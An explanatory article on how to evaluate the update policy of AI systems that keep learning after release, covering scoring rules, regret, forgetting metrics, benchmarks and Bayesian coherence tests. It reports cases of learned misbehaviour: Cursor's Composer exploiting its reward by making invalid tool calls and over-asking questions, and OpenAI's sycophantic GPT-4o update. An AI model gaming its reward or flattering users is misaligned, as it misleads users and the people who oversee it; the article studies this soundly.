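# How to Evaluate the Update Policy of an AI System That Keeps Learning After Release

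## What an update policy is and which systems have one

An AI system that keeps learning after release changes in response to what happens while people use it. Developers create the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants in a long training run, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough to release. They have usually then left the weights unchanged until the next version. Systems now also change between versions. They take in information during a conversation and keep records that they read back weeks later. In a few products, the developer also retrains the weights on users' reactions several times a day.

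An AI system's update policy is the rule that determines how experience changes the system. Evaluating this rule is different from evaluating the model at release, because a pre-release test describes only the version tested, and a system that keeps learning may have changed since. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) argues that current evaluation practice treats such systems as finished, and proposes testing the whole path a system takes as it learns.

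### From one state to the next

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its internal state, meaning whatever it carries forward that can affect its next answer: earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories, weights. An update policy takes that state, adds three things from the latest exchange, and returns the next state:

next state = U(present state, input, output, feedback)

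In a code-completion tool, for example, the state includes the model's weights, the input is the file open on the programmer's screen, the output is the line the tool suggests, and the feedback is the keypress that accepts or rejects it. The formula includes the output because the meaning of a keypress depends on what the tool suggested. Feedback can be empty, as when someone reads an answer and leaves. U doesn't have to be deterministic, since two training runs on the same data can draw different random samples and finish with different weights. A frozen system is the limiting case, in which the update policy always returns the state it started from.

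A slightly different formalism comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, define a "learning rule" that maps the whole history of a system's actions and observations to a probability distribution over policies. In that field, a policy is how the system behaves given its picture of the situation. Their learning rule is therefore an update policy, and their policy is what an update policy produces. The two definitions are compatible, because applying U to each event in turn, starting from the released state, gives a result that depends on the whole history.

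Evaluators need to distinguish the rule, one application of it, and the resulting model, because each can be good while another is bad. For example, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, company post, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if they show no significant regression.

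Those tests exist because a sensible rule can still produce a bad update. User feedback is noisy, and a new version may be worse than the old one in ways nobody foresaw.

A faulty rule can also produce a good update. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader or a terminal command. Composer therefore received no penalty for invalid calls, and training pushed it towards making them on tasks it was likely to fail. A particular update could still improve the model despite this flaw, and a test of that version might well show a gain while the flaw remained. Cursor fixed the update policy by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

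A model can also go wrong through a series of updates that each look harmless. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and asking a clarifying question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. Asking is often right, and a version that asks slightly more often than the last would probably alarm nobody. But the incentive to ask never reversed, however often Composer asked. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes. The company noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

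### Where the change is kept

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort learning systems by where they store what they have learnt. They distinguish three levels, which a single product can combine.

| Place | How long the change lasts | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends | The one conversation | Start a new session |
| Stored memory | Across sessions, until someone or the system deletes or overwrites the record | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Delete the record |
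| Weights | Across sessions, until a later update alters them | Everyone who uses that model, or one user if the developer keeps separate copies | Restore an earlier saved version |

In-context learning is the most common of these. The model's input includes the conversation so far, so a correction in the third message can change the answer to the tenth without changing the weights. This effect ends with the session, but the results of actions taken during the session can outlast it. For example, an agent that sends an email based on a mistaken correction can't undo this when the session ends.

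Stored memory includes chatbots' memory features, the notes and "skills" files that agents write for later use, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to its input. In each case, a record affects the system by re-entering its context, so deleting a faulty record is usually an effective fix. Deletion is less complete when the record has led to others. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that stored content biases what the system retrieves next and can reinforce itself, so an error may remain after the entry that introduced it is deleted.

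Weight updates are harder to undo. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an operator can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but there is no reliable way to selectively remove a harmful pattern that training has put into the weights. A developer that keeps saved versions can go back to one, but this discards everything the system has learnt since, good and bad. Some weight changes are easier to isolate. Low-rank adaptation, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares to a sticky note in a cookbook, adds small trainable layers on top of a frozen base model, and a developer can remove them later.

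### Beliefs and behaviour

An update can change what a system treats as true, or what it does given what it treats as true. For an assistant that answers patients' questions for a medical clinic, "the clinic now closes at five" is an update of the first kind and "refuse less often" is one of the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly distinguish factual knowledge from capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A fact affects the situations in which it comes up, whereas a propensity shows across many tasks. For example, a wrong closing time misleads people who ask about closing times, while a change to the refusal threshold affects every risky request.

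Evaluators must also check the two against different things. They can confirm the closing time by calling the clinic. How often an assistant should refuse depends on what its developer, its users and the law require, so observation alone can't settle it.

The same event can lead to either kind of update, depending on the update policy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes respond to a refusal by saying that they are security professionals who need the material for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems). Many of them are telling the truth. The system might record that a particular user works in security, which is a belief about one person. If it instead updates its weights on whatever satisfied users, thousands of such exchanges could make it less likely to refuse requests from any user,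 without any attack or any decision by the developer.

Memory and weights can each affect both what a system believes and how it behaves. A memory file can hold an instruction, such as "keep answers short", and weights hold many facts.

### Who carries out the update

The system makes some updates itself. In a conversation, no one reviews the user's message before it affects the next answer. In many memory features, the model chooses what to store. The rule it uses is then partly in its weights, where no one can read it, so an evaluator has to infer the rule from what the system stores and what it ignores.

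A developer's retraining pipeline is easier to inspect. People write its reward function and can amend it, as Cursor did twice. After computing new weights, the developer can also apply an admission test, a check that the update must pass before it replaces the version in use. Such pipelines are now for sale. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own applications, gather data on its performance, and retrain it automatically. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use the platform to train models for contract analysis and company valuation.

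Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off fine-tuning by users and new versions from providers, because neither adapts continuously and autonomously. Cursor is hard to classify this way, since it ships a checkpoint every five hours. Each checkpoint is formally a new version, but in practice the model is updated continually. Cursor does have an update policy if we define one as a standing rule for how users' reactions shape the next model.

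Systems that rewrite their own weights remain experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November paper by researchers at six US universities. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems withheld from the model. Every session began from the original weights, so the experiment measured only single updates, not the effect of accumulating them. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. No one had independently replicated the result by late November, and the researchers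 want a person to approve each model made this way.

### Which products learn in late 2026

Learning through context and memory is common. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude as current examples. According to Transformer, Claude appears to remember a user because it consults a separate database, and telling a model that it did well does not change its weights.

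Some narrower products are frequently retrained on user reactions. Cursor first did this with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the update policy with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so training teaches the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. The method requires feedback on the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor must deploy each new version before it can compute the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

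Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Because the training rewarded acceptance, these figures show that it achieved its aim, but they give little evidence of whether programmers wrote better code. The figures for Composer are somewhat more relevant to that question. In Cursor's own comparison tests, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

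Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, which is not a language model, has updated itself from the results of its own matches since 2021, according to Behdin and colleagues. They credit it with more than $30 million a year in additional revenue.

Current general-purpose models do not seem to update their weights continuously with use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a June paper on AI governance, still called current language models largely static and blamed catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it acquires new ones. Releases since then are consistent with this. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a how-to site, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, with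 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A gap like this is expected if the weights stay fixed after training, but it does not prove on its own that they do.

Research is moving towards such models. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports on a method that Google Research published on 27 October 2026, in which a model periodically stops taking input, moves what it has learned in context into its long-term weights, and then trains on data it generated itself. Google had presented this as research and had not shipped it. News searches up to early December 2026 found no released general-purpose model with continuous weight updates, but they could have missed one.

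### Three standards for judging an update policy

The standard of good outcomes concerns whether a policy's updates turn out well, for instance by making the system more accurate or more useful. The standard of reliability concerns how often the policy yields acceptable results over the streams of experience it is likely to encounter. The standard of conformity concerns whether the updates and the resulting behaviour satisfy requirements written down beforehand.

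They can disagree about a single event. Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a patient that the doors close at six, and the patient replies that they now close at five. The patient is right, but the assistant accepts the correction without checking it and saves it in a memory that serves all patients.

The update had a good outcome, since the next patient who asks will arrive on time. It does worse on reliability. If one in five corrections from patients is wrong, a policy of accepting them all will store errors at that rate, even though this correction was right. Conformity depends on the clinic's written rules. If they require the assistant to check any change of hours against the clinic's website before saving it, the update broke them. Had the patient been wrong, the outcome would have been bad, but the judgments on reliability and conformity would be the same.

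## Judging updates by their outcomes

When the clinic's assistant stored the correct closing time, the outcome was good because the next patient arrived before the clinic closed. That single outcome is easy to judge, but a system that learns from thousands of exchanges will get better at some things and worse at others, so an evaluator needs a way to score it and a baseline for comparison.

### Scoring each prediction before its answer arrives

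One way to test a learner is to have it predict the next event, show it what happened, let it learn from the answer, and repeat. The statistician Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, described this as the prequential approach, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential". The evaluator adds up the losses:

cumulative loss = loss(f₁, x₁) + loss(f₂, x₂) + … + loss(fₙ, xₙ)

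Here fᵢ is the system's forecast of event i, made after seeing only the earlier events, and xᵢ is what then happened. Dawid calls this timing condition "no peeping" in his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. It stops an observation from helping to forecast itself, which would make the learner look better than it is. According to the abstract of his tutorial *Prequential Analysis*, the method also removes a subtler bias. In cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts, two observations can each help to forecast the other. This can't happen when forecasts use only past events. Products that learn from users' reactions, such as Cursor Tab, often produce data in the right order anyway.

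The loss for each forecast comes from a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a stated probability by its distance from what turned out true. Let p be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − x)². The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the system gave to what actually happened. Both rules are proper, which means, as Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, put it, that a correct forecast achieves the lowest expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event's real chance is q, the expected loss from stating p is

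q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q. The absolute difference |p − x|, another plausible score, is not proper. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 receives only 0.30, so a developer who selected updates by this rule would favour overconfident systems.

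Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a system gives a 99% probability to an event that doesn't happen, its penalty is 0.98 on the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. The logarithmic score therefore suits an evaluator who worries most about confident errors.

Suppose a system forecasts the probability that a programmer will accept each of three suggestions. It starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.7 after the programmer accepts the first suggestion and to 0.8 after the second. The programmer rejects the third. The system's Brier losses are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.64, a total of 0.98. A frozen copy that forecasts 0.5 every time has a total loss of 0.75, so learning made the forecasts worse on this short record.

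### Regret against the best fixed alternative

Cumulative loss is hard to interpret alone, since some streams are harder to predict than others. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the loss of the best alternative that never changes:

regret = cumulative loss of the learner − cumulative loss of the best fixed alternative

The evaluator chooses this alternative in hindsight. In the example above, the best constant forecast is two-thirds, which has a loss of 0.67, so the learner's regret is 0.31. Some regret is normal, because no learner could have known at the start to forecast two-thirds. Evaluators can check whether regret per prediction shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer, which would mean that the learner eventually does about as well as the best fixed choice.

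Doing better than the best fixed answer is a low standard when the world changes. Suppose a clinic closes at six for 50 days and at five for the next 50. An assistant that always gives the same closing time is wrong on at least 50 days. One that starts with the right time and corrects itself after one mistake is wrong on one day, so its regret is 1 − 50 = −49. But an assistant that takes 40 days to notice the change still has a regret of −10, even though it gave patients the wrong time for almost six weeks.

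An evaluator who measures regret also assumes that the fixed alternative would have faced the same events. Behdin and colleagues point out that a recommendation system's suggestions change its users' preferences, and that this feedback loop can also cause drift. Similarly, each match Lyft makes moves a driver and so affects which matches are possible next. An evaluator can't work out from the logs alone what another system would have faced. Before Lyft released its learning system everywhere, it ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems over time.

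### Measuring what a system forgets

Cumulative loss and regret cover only the events that occur. If nobody asks a coding assistant about an older programming language for a month, neither measure will reveal that it has lost the skill. To detect the loss, the evaluator has to test that skill directly.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed the measures that researchers still use. The system learns T tasks in sequence, and after each one the evaluator tests it on all of them. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after learning task i. Then

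final average accuracy = [R(T, 1) + R(T, 2) + … + R(T, T)] / T

backward transfer = the average of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over tasks 1 to T − 1

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the system learned it. A negative value means that the system has forgotten. A positive value means that later learning improved earlier skills. (Forward transfer, a companion measure, captures how much earlier learning helps with tasks the system has yet to train on.)

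Here is an example with three updates, each of which teaches one task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After update 2 | 0.82 | 0.88 | |
| After update 3 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Final average accuracy is (0.75 + 0.84 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.833. Backward transfer is [(0.75 − 0.90) + (0.84 − 0.88)] / 2 = −0.095, so the system lost an average of 9.5 percentage points of accuracy on the two earlier tasks.

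Evaluators need both final accuracy and backward transfer, because a system can avoid forgetting by learning little. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. When they gave every task its own small network, backward transfer was zero but final accuracy was only 0.56. A single network that learned the tasks in turn reached an accuracy of 0.53, with backward transfer of −0.08. When they trained it for five passes per task instead of one, accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. Their method stores some examples from each earlier task and alters any weight change that would increase the error on those examples. With one pass per task, it reached an accuracy of 0.86, with backward transfer of +0.05.

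### The choice of reference model

Suppose that the released model in the three-task example scored 0.70 on every task. After update 3 the system is better than that on all three, so it has forgotten and yet has regressed on nothing. The verdict depends on the reference model, the version against which the evaluator compares the updated system:

| Reference for the system after update 3 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
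|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.21 |
| Version that had just learned the task | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Version just before update 3 | −0.07 | −0.04 | no earlier score |

If the released model had instead scored 0.80 on every task, the system would now be five points worse on task 1 than at release. Backward transfer would still be −0.095, because the formula doesn't use the released model's score.

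The right reference depends on the decision. A developer can compare the updated model with the released model to judge whether the whole series of updates has been worthwhile. An engineer who wants to know whether training is overwriting old skills can compare it with the version that had just learned each task. The version in use is the natural reference for deciding whether to install today's update, although small losses can then add up over successive approvals.

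Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, a November benchmark for updating self-driving software, give an equation that connects two of these comparisons. For T tasks it is

change since release = average gain just after learning each task + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

In the example, this is 0.197 − (2/3 × 0.095) = 0.133. Backward transfer leaves out the first term on the right, so if training on a task makes a system worse at that task from the start, the system can have no measurable forgetting and still be worse than the one it replaced.

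### Changing one choice at a time

Li and colleagues found this in one of their two driving planners, programs that choose a car's path from the positions of the objects around it. They updated each planner on seven groups of scenarios from real driving logs. They tried four training methods, each in three streams: a main order, the same order with a different random seed, and the reverse order, for 24 runs in total. Their default test ran the final version in simulation and compared it with the deployed model. They then changed one part of the test at a time.

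An open-loop driving test measures how far the planned path lies from the one an expert driver took. A closed-loop test simulates what happens when the planner is in control. For the planner PlanTF, 6 of 12 final versions scored better than the deployed model on the open-loop test, but all 12 scored worse on the closed-loop measures. A company that released updates based on the open-loop result would have approved six versions that scored lower in simulated driving, although several of those differences were within the margin of error.

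Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the average closed-loop score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.135 below the deployed model's. A test for forgetting would have missed this loss because it compares later scores with those from just after the planner trained on each group, and almost all of the loss was already present by then. Backward transfer, which measures that later change, was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.096 to +0.086. The average stayed steady even though many individual outcomes changed. Across 576 comparisons on previously learned groups, the planner began to fail 116 scenarios it had passed and to pass 117 it had failed. Some of this is noise, since two runs that differed only in their random seed also had different outcomes on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

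Li and colleagues next averaged the score over every stage of learning. For the second planner, Diffusion Planner, retraining all the weights gave a final score 0.220 higher than training small added modules, but an average score 0.054 lower. The difference in averages was borderline significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The version with added modules had driven well until its last update, which badly damaged it. Anyone who relied on the system throughout would have been better off with that version, despite its lower final score.

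The damage came from a group labelled "stationary", and the order of the groups determined whether that damage affected the final score. Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the training data, scored 0.510 higher than training without it when that group came last, and 0.460 higher with a different seed. In reverse order the difference was 0.011, too small to detect, because later updates had largely repaired the model trained without replay.

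These results show that evaluation choices can change a verdict, but not how often they do. The open-loop test reversed the verdict, whereas changing the reference or the order only made a clear difference undetectable. No training method measurably improved on the deployed model in closed-loop driving in any of the 24 runs. The main set of 56 scenarios could detect only large differences, but every final version that Li and colleagues tested on a larger set of 630 also scored below the deployed model. The update stream was artificial because they made it by regrouping existing logs.

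They recommend always comparing the updated model with the deployed one and counting the cases that go from pass to fail. They also recommend keeping one group of scenarios out of all updates and using it only for testing. With replay, Diffusion Planner showed little forgetting on the groups it trained on, but its average path error on the held-out group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. A change in how the team handled the weights may explain part of that increase. Backward transfer doesn't measure this kind of loss because it covers only the tasks in the stream.

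### Scoring language agents on what they learn

The same problem arises with language agents, where a strong model may score well without learning anything. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on every problem. The difference between the two scores is the gain. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table and column names, and it scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

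To combine six such tasks, Asawa and colleagues express the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

They also report a normalised reward, which replaces each system's own score without experience with that of one fixed model, GPT-5.4. These are four of the 12 systems they tested:

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) |
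|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Notes it writes for itself | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Notes it writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 |

Of the two note-taking systems, GPT-5.4 has the higher reward, although the margins of error overlap, and Sonnet gains more than twice as much from experience. Gemini also improves with experience, but it still scores lower than GPT-5.4 does without any. Someone assessing the update policy would care more about gain than reward, though a customer choosing a product would care more about reward.

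The highest gain was 25.4%, from a system that simply kept the whole history in context. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Gain can make a system look better than it is when its performance without memory is very poor. In the database task, much of the gain arose because the version without memory often scored zero.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison in five domains, between working through 100 related subtasks in sequence and doing each one independently. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) instead tests how far agents get in 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that must be passed in order. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. Across 17 systems, feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the share of levels passed by a median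 of 5.3 percentage points. These figures are harder to interpret as learning, because the completion rate also reflects the model's initial ability and the 5.3 points include the benefit of a second attempt at the same work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of these measures depend on the score reflecting something worth having. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update did well on the company's measures, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

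According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had individually looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

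Before release, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

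The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared because they measured, among other user reactions, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had trained the model on. A favourable result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked, as the acceptance rate did for Cursor Tab.

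In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That might help with flattery that users tire of, but some people may be happy with a flattering assistant indefinitely. In its later account, OpenAI went further, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

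### Actual and expected outcomes

One objection to judging by outcomes is that a bad policy sometimes gets lucky and a good one unlucky. The usual reply is that evaluators should use the expected loss, which averages the loss over the streams of experience a system might meet, weighting each by its probability. In the earlier example, the learner lost 0.98 and its frozen copy 0.75. But if each suggestion had an 80% chance of acceptance, the learner's three forecasts had an expected loss of 0.58, against 0.75 for the copy. In that case, raising the forecasts was the right update, and the learner's higher loss was due to an unlucky rejection.

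Evaluators can also compare policies for the clinic's assistant by their expected outcomes. If one correction in five is wrong, accepting every correction leaves the assistant with the wrong hours 20% of the time, and ignoring every correction leaves it with the wrong hours 80% of the time. Checking the website before saving a correction would be better than either policy, unless the checks took a great deal of time or money.

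Dawid's weak prequential principle holds that a forecasting system should be assessed only on the forecasts it actually made, not on what it would have done on other sequences. This has a practical advantage, because anyone can check a record, whereas calculating an expected loss requires someone to supply probabilities. If those probabilities come from the system itself, as in the theorem that conditionalisation maximises expected accuracy, a system with badly mistaken beliefs may rate its own policy highly.

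The two positions are easier to reconcile if we treat the record as evidence about expected performance. Dawid himself describes the basic idea as using past performance to assess future performance. Henzi and Ziegel do this while forecasts are still coming in by calculating an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the supposedly better forecaster has no real advantage. In that case, a value of 20 or more has at most a 5% chance of occurring. Tests like this deal well with luck in frequent events but much less well with luck in rare ones, since an assistant that saves every correction unchecked might run for a year before a patient gives it a dangerous falsehood.

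An expected loss can include harm that appears late, but only if the evaluator looks far enough ahead. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days because it showed in ordinary conversations. If the model had instead made people gradually more dependent on its advice, a few days of monitoring would probably have missed it. Frequent updates make such harm harder to trace. With an update every five hours, a problem that takes a week to appear shows up more than 30 versions after the update that caused it.

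Appealing to expected outcomes does least to answer the objection that the score is only a proxy for what matters. Averaging over more users or more possible streams gives a better estimate of the same proxy. A larger A/B test of GPT-4o would have measured more precisely how much people liked the update, but not whether its answers were good for them. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy to find that out, and someone has to decide which answers are too agreeable before such a test can score them.

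## Scoring in-context updates against Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem specifies how far a piece of evidence should move a credence (a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability). A user's opinion can be such evidence, so when a model and its user disagree about a fact, evaluators can use the theorem to judge whether the model moves too far toward the user's view. They can score many of the updates a model makes during a conversation this way without knowing who was right.

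### One update worked through

Conditionalisation is the rule that, after learning some evidence, a reasoner's credence in a claim should equal its earlier credence in the claim given that evidence. Suppose a coding assistant has a credence of 0.2 that a function contains a bug. It runs a test that fails with probability 0.8 if the bug is there and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall probability of a failure is then

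(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32

and the assistant's credence should become

after a failure: (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.32 = 0.5

after a pass: (0.2 × 0.2) / 0.68 = 0.059

The calculation is shorter in odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the old odds are 1 to 4 and the ratio for a failure is 4, so the new odds are even.

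The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, equals the prior: (0.32 × 0.5) + (0.68 × 0.059) = 0.2. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It holds for any test, so a reasoner who expects to be more confident afterward already has grounds to be more confident now.

Suppose another assistant, with the same starting credence, moves to 0.7 after a failure and 0.06 after a pass. Its expected credence is (0.32 × 0.7) + (0.68 × 0.06) ≈ 0.265. Anyone who knows how it updates can predict before the test runs that its credence will rise by about 0.065 on average, so its credence lacks the martingale property.

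Having the property doesn't make an update correct. An assistant that stays at 0.2 whatever happens has it. So does one that falls to 0.1 after a failure and rises to 0.247 after a pass, although it moves the wrong way each time. Evaluators therefore use several tests, which differ in how much they need to know:

| Test | What it measures | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Coherence Coefficient | Whether credences move in line with the model's own likelihood ratios | The model's probabilities for the claims before and after the evidence, and for the evidence under each claim |
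| Martingale test | Whether the change is predictable from the present credence | Credences before and after, over many cases |
| Order-invariance test | Whether the same evidence in a different order leads to the same credence | Evidence whose order carries no information |
| Comparison with an exact answer | How far the credence is from the correct one | The right prior and the process that produced the evidence |

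Only the comparison with an exact answer requires the evaluator to know how the evidence arose, which usually limits it to artificial tasks.

### Coherence with the model's own probabilities

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, July 2025). In one of their examples, the text is about literature and the model has to complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They measure how the odds between the two names change when the text adds that the speaker prefers social observers. In separate runs, they measure how probable the model finds that preference when the favourite author is Austen and when it is Shakespeare. Then

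expected update = ln[P(evidence | claim 1) / P(evidence | claim 2)]

observed update = ln(odds after the evidence) − ln(odds before it)

The coefficient is the correlation between the two. For a perfect Bayesian they are equal in every case and the coefficient is 1.

Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 cases in ten categories, for models from five families. These are the smaller and larger models they compare in three of those families:

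| Model | Parameters (billions) | Updates in the right direction | Coefficient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 64.4% | 0.477 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 67.9% | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 73.8% | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 74.7% | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 74.3% | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 75.8% | 0.743 | 0.482 |

The coefficient rose with model size in nearly every comparison, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. But in about a quarter of cases, even the best model tested updated in the opposite direction from the one its own likelihoods implied.

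A correlation also doesn't measure how large the updates are. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. The gradient, the slope of observed against expected updates, does measure this. It should be 1 but was below 1 in every model. At the largest Qwen model's gradient of 0.482, a failed test would move the coding assistant from 0.2 to about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

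Noise in the expected updates flattens the slope, so measurement error may explain some of this shortfall. Imran and colleagues also found lower slopes where the model assigned the evidence a lower probability, and they leave the cause open. The models they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

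### Predictable changes of mind

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether a model's first opinion predicts how its opinion will change as it reasons. They fit a straight line across many questions:

change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant + error

If the Martingale Score, M, is 0.1, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.9 gains on average 0.08 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.1. This tendency is called belief entrenchment.

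They tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 settings, averaging 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on contested opinions. A prompt to think critically barely changed the overall average (0.072, compared with 0.075 with no prompt). In debates about forecasts, however, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

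One problem with this regression is that it uses what actually happened, while the martingale property concerns what the reasoner itself expects. Suppose the function contains the bug in half the cases where the assistant's credence is 0.2. The test run on the function then fails half the time, and an assistant that conditionalises perfectly ends up with an average credence of 0.28. Its credence rises predictably because it started too low. A model that starts out too cautious about both likely and unlikely claims would have a positive M for the same reason.

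He and colleagues have some evidence against this innocent explanation. In forecasting, settings with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, whereas correcting an overcautious start should improve forecasts. They didn't establish the same link for paper review. Their experiments cover only changes from a model's own reasoning and leave its response to new outside evidence for later work.

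In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a model that answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and can see its earlier answers. Because the model receives no new information from outside, its current forecast of its tenth answer should match its forecast of the next one, as the martingale property requires. According to Kim and colleagues, Falck and colleagues had already found failures of this property in 2024, on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. Kim and colleagues used ordinary test questions and two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

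In their Llama example, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They reduced the drift by putting a few answers the model had given independently into its context, and reduced it further by training the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

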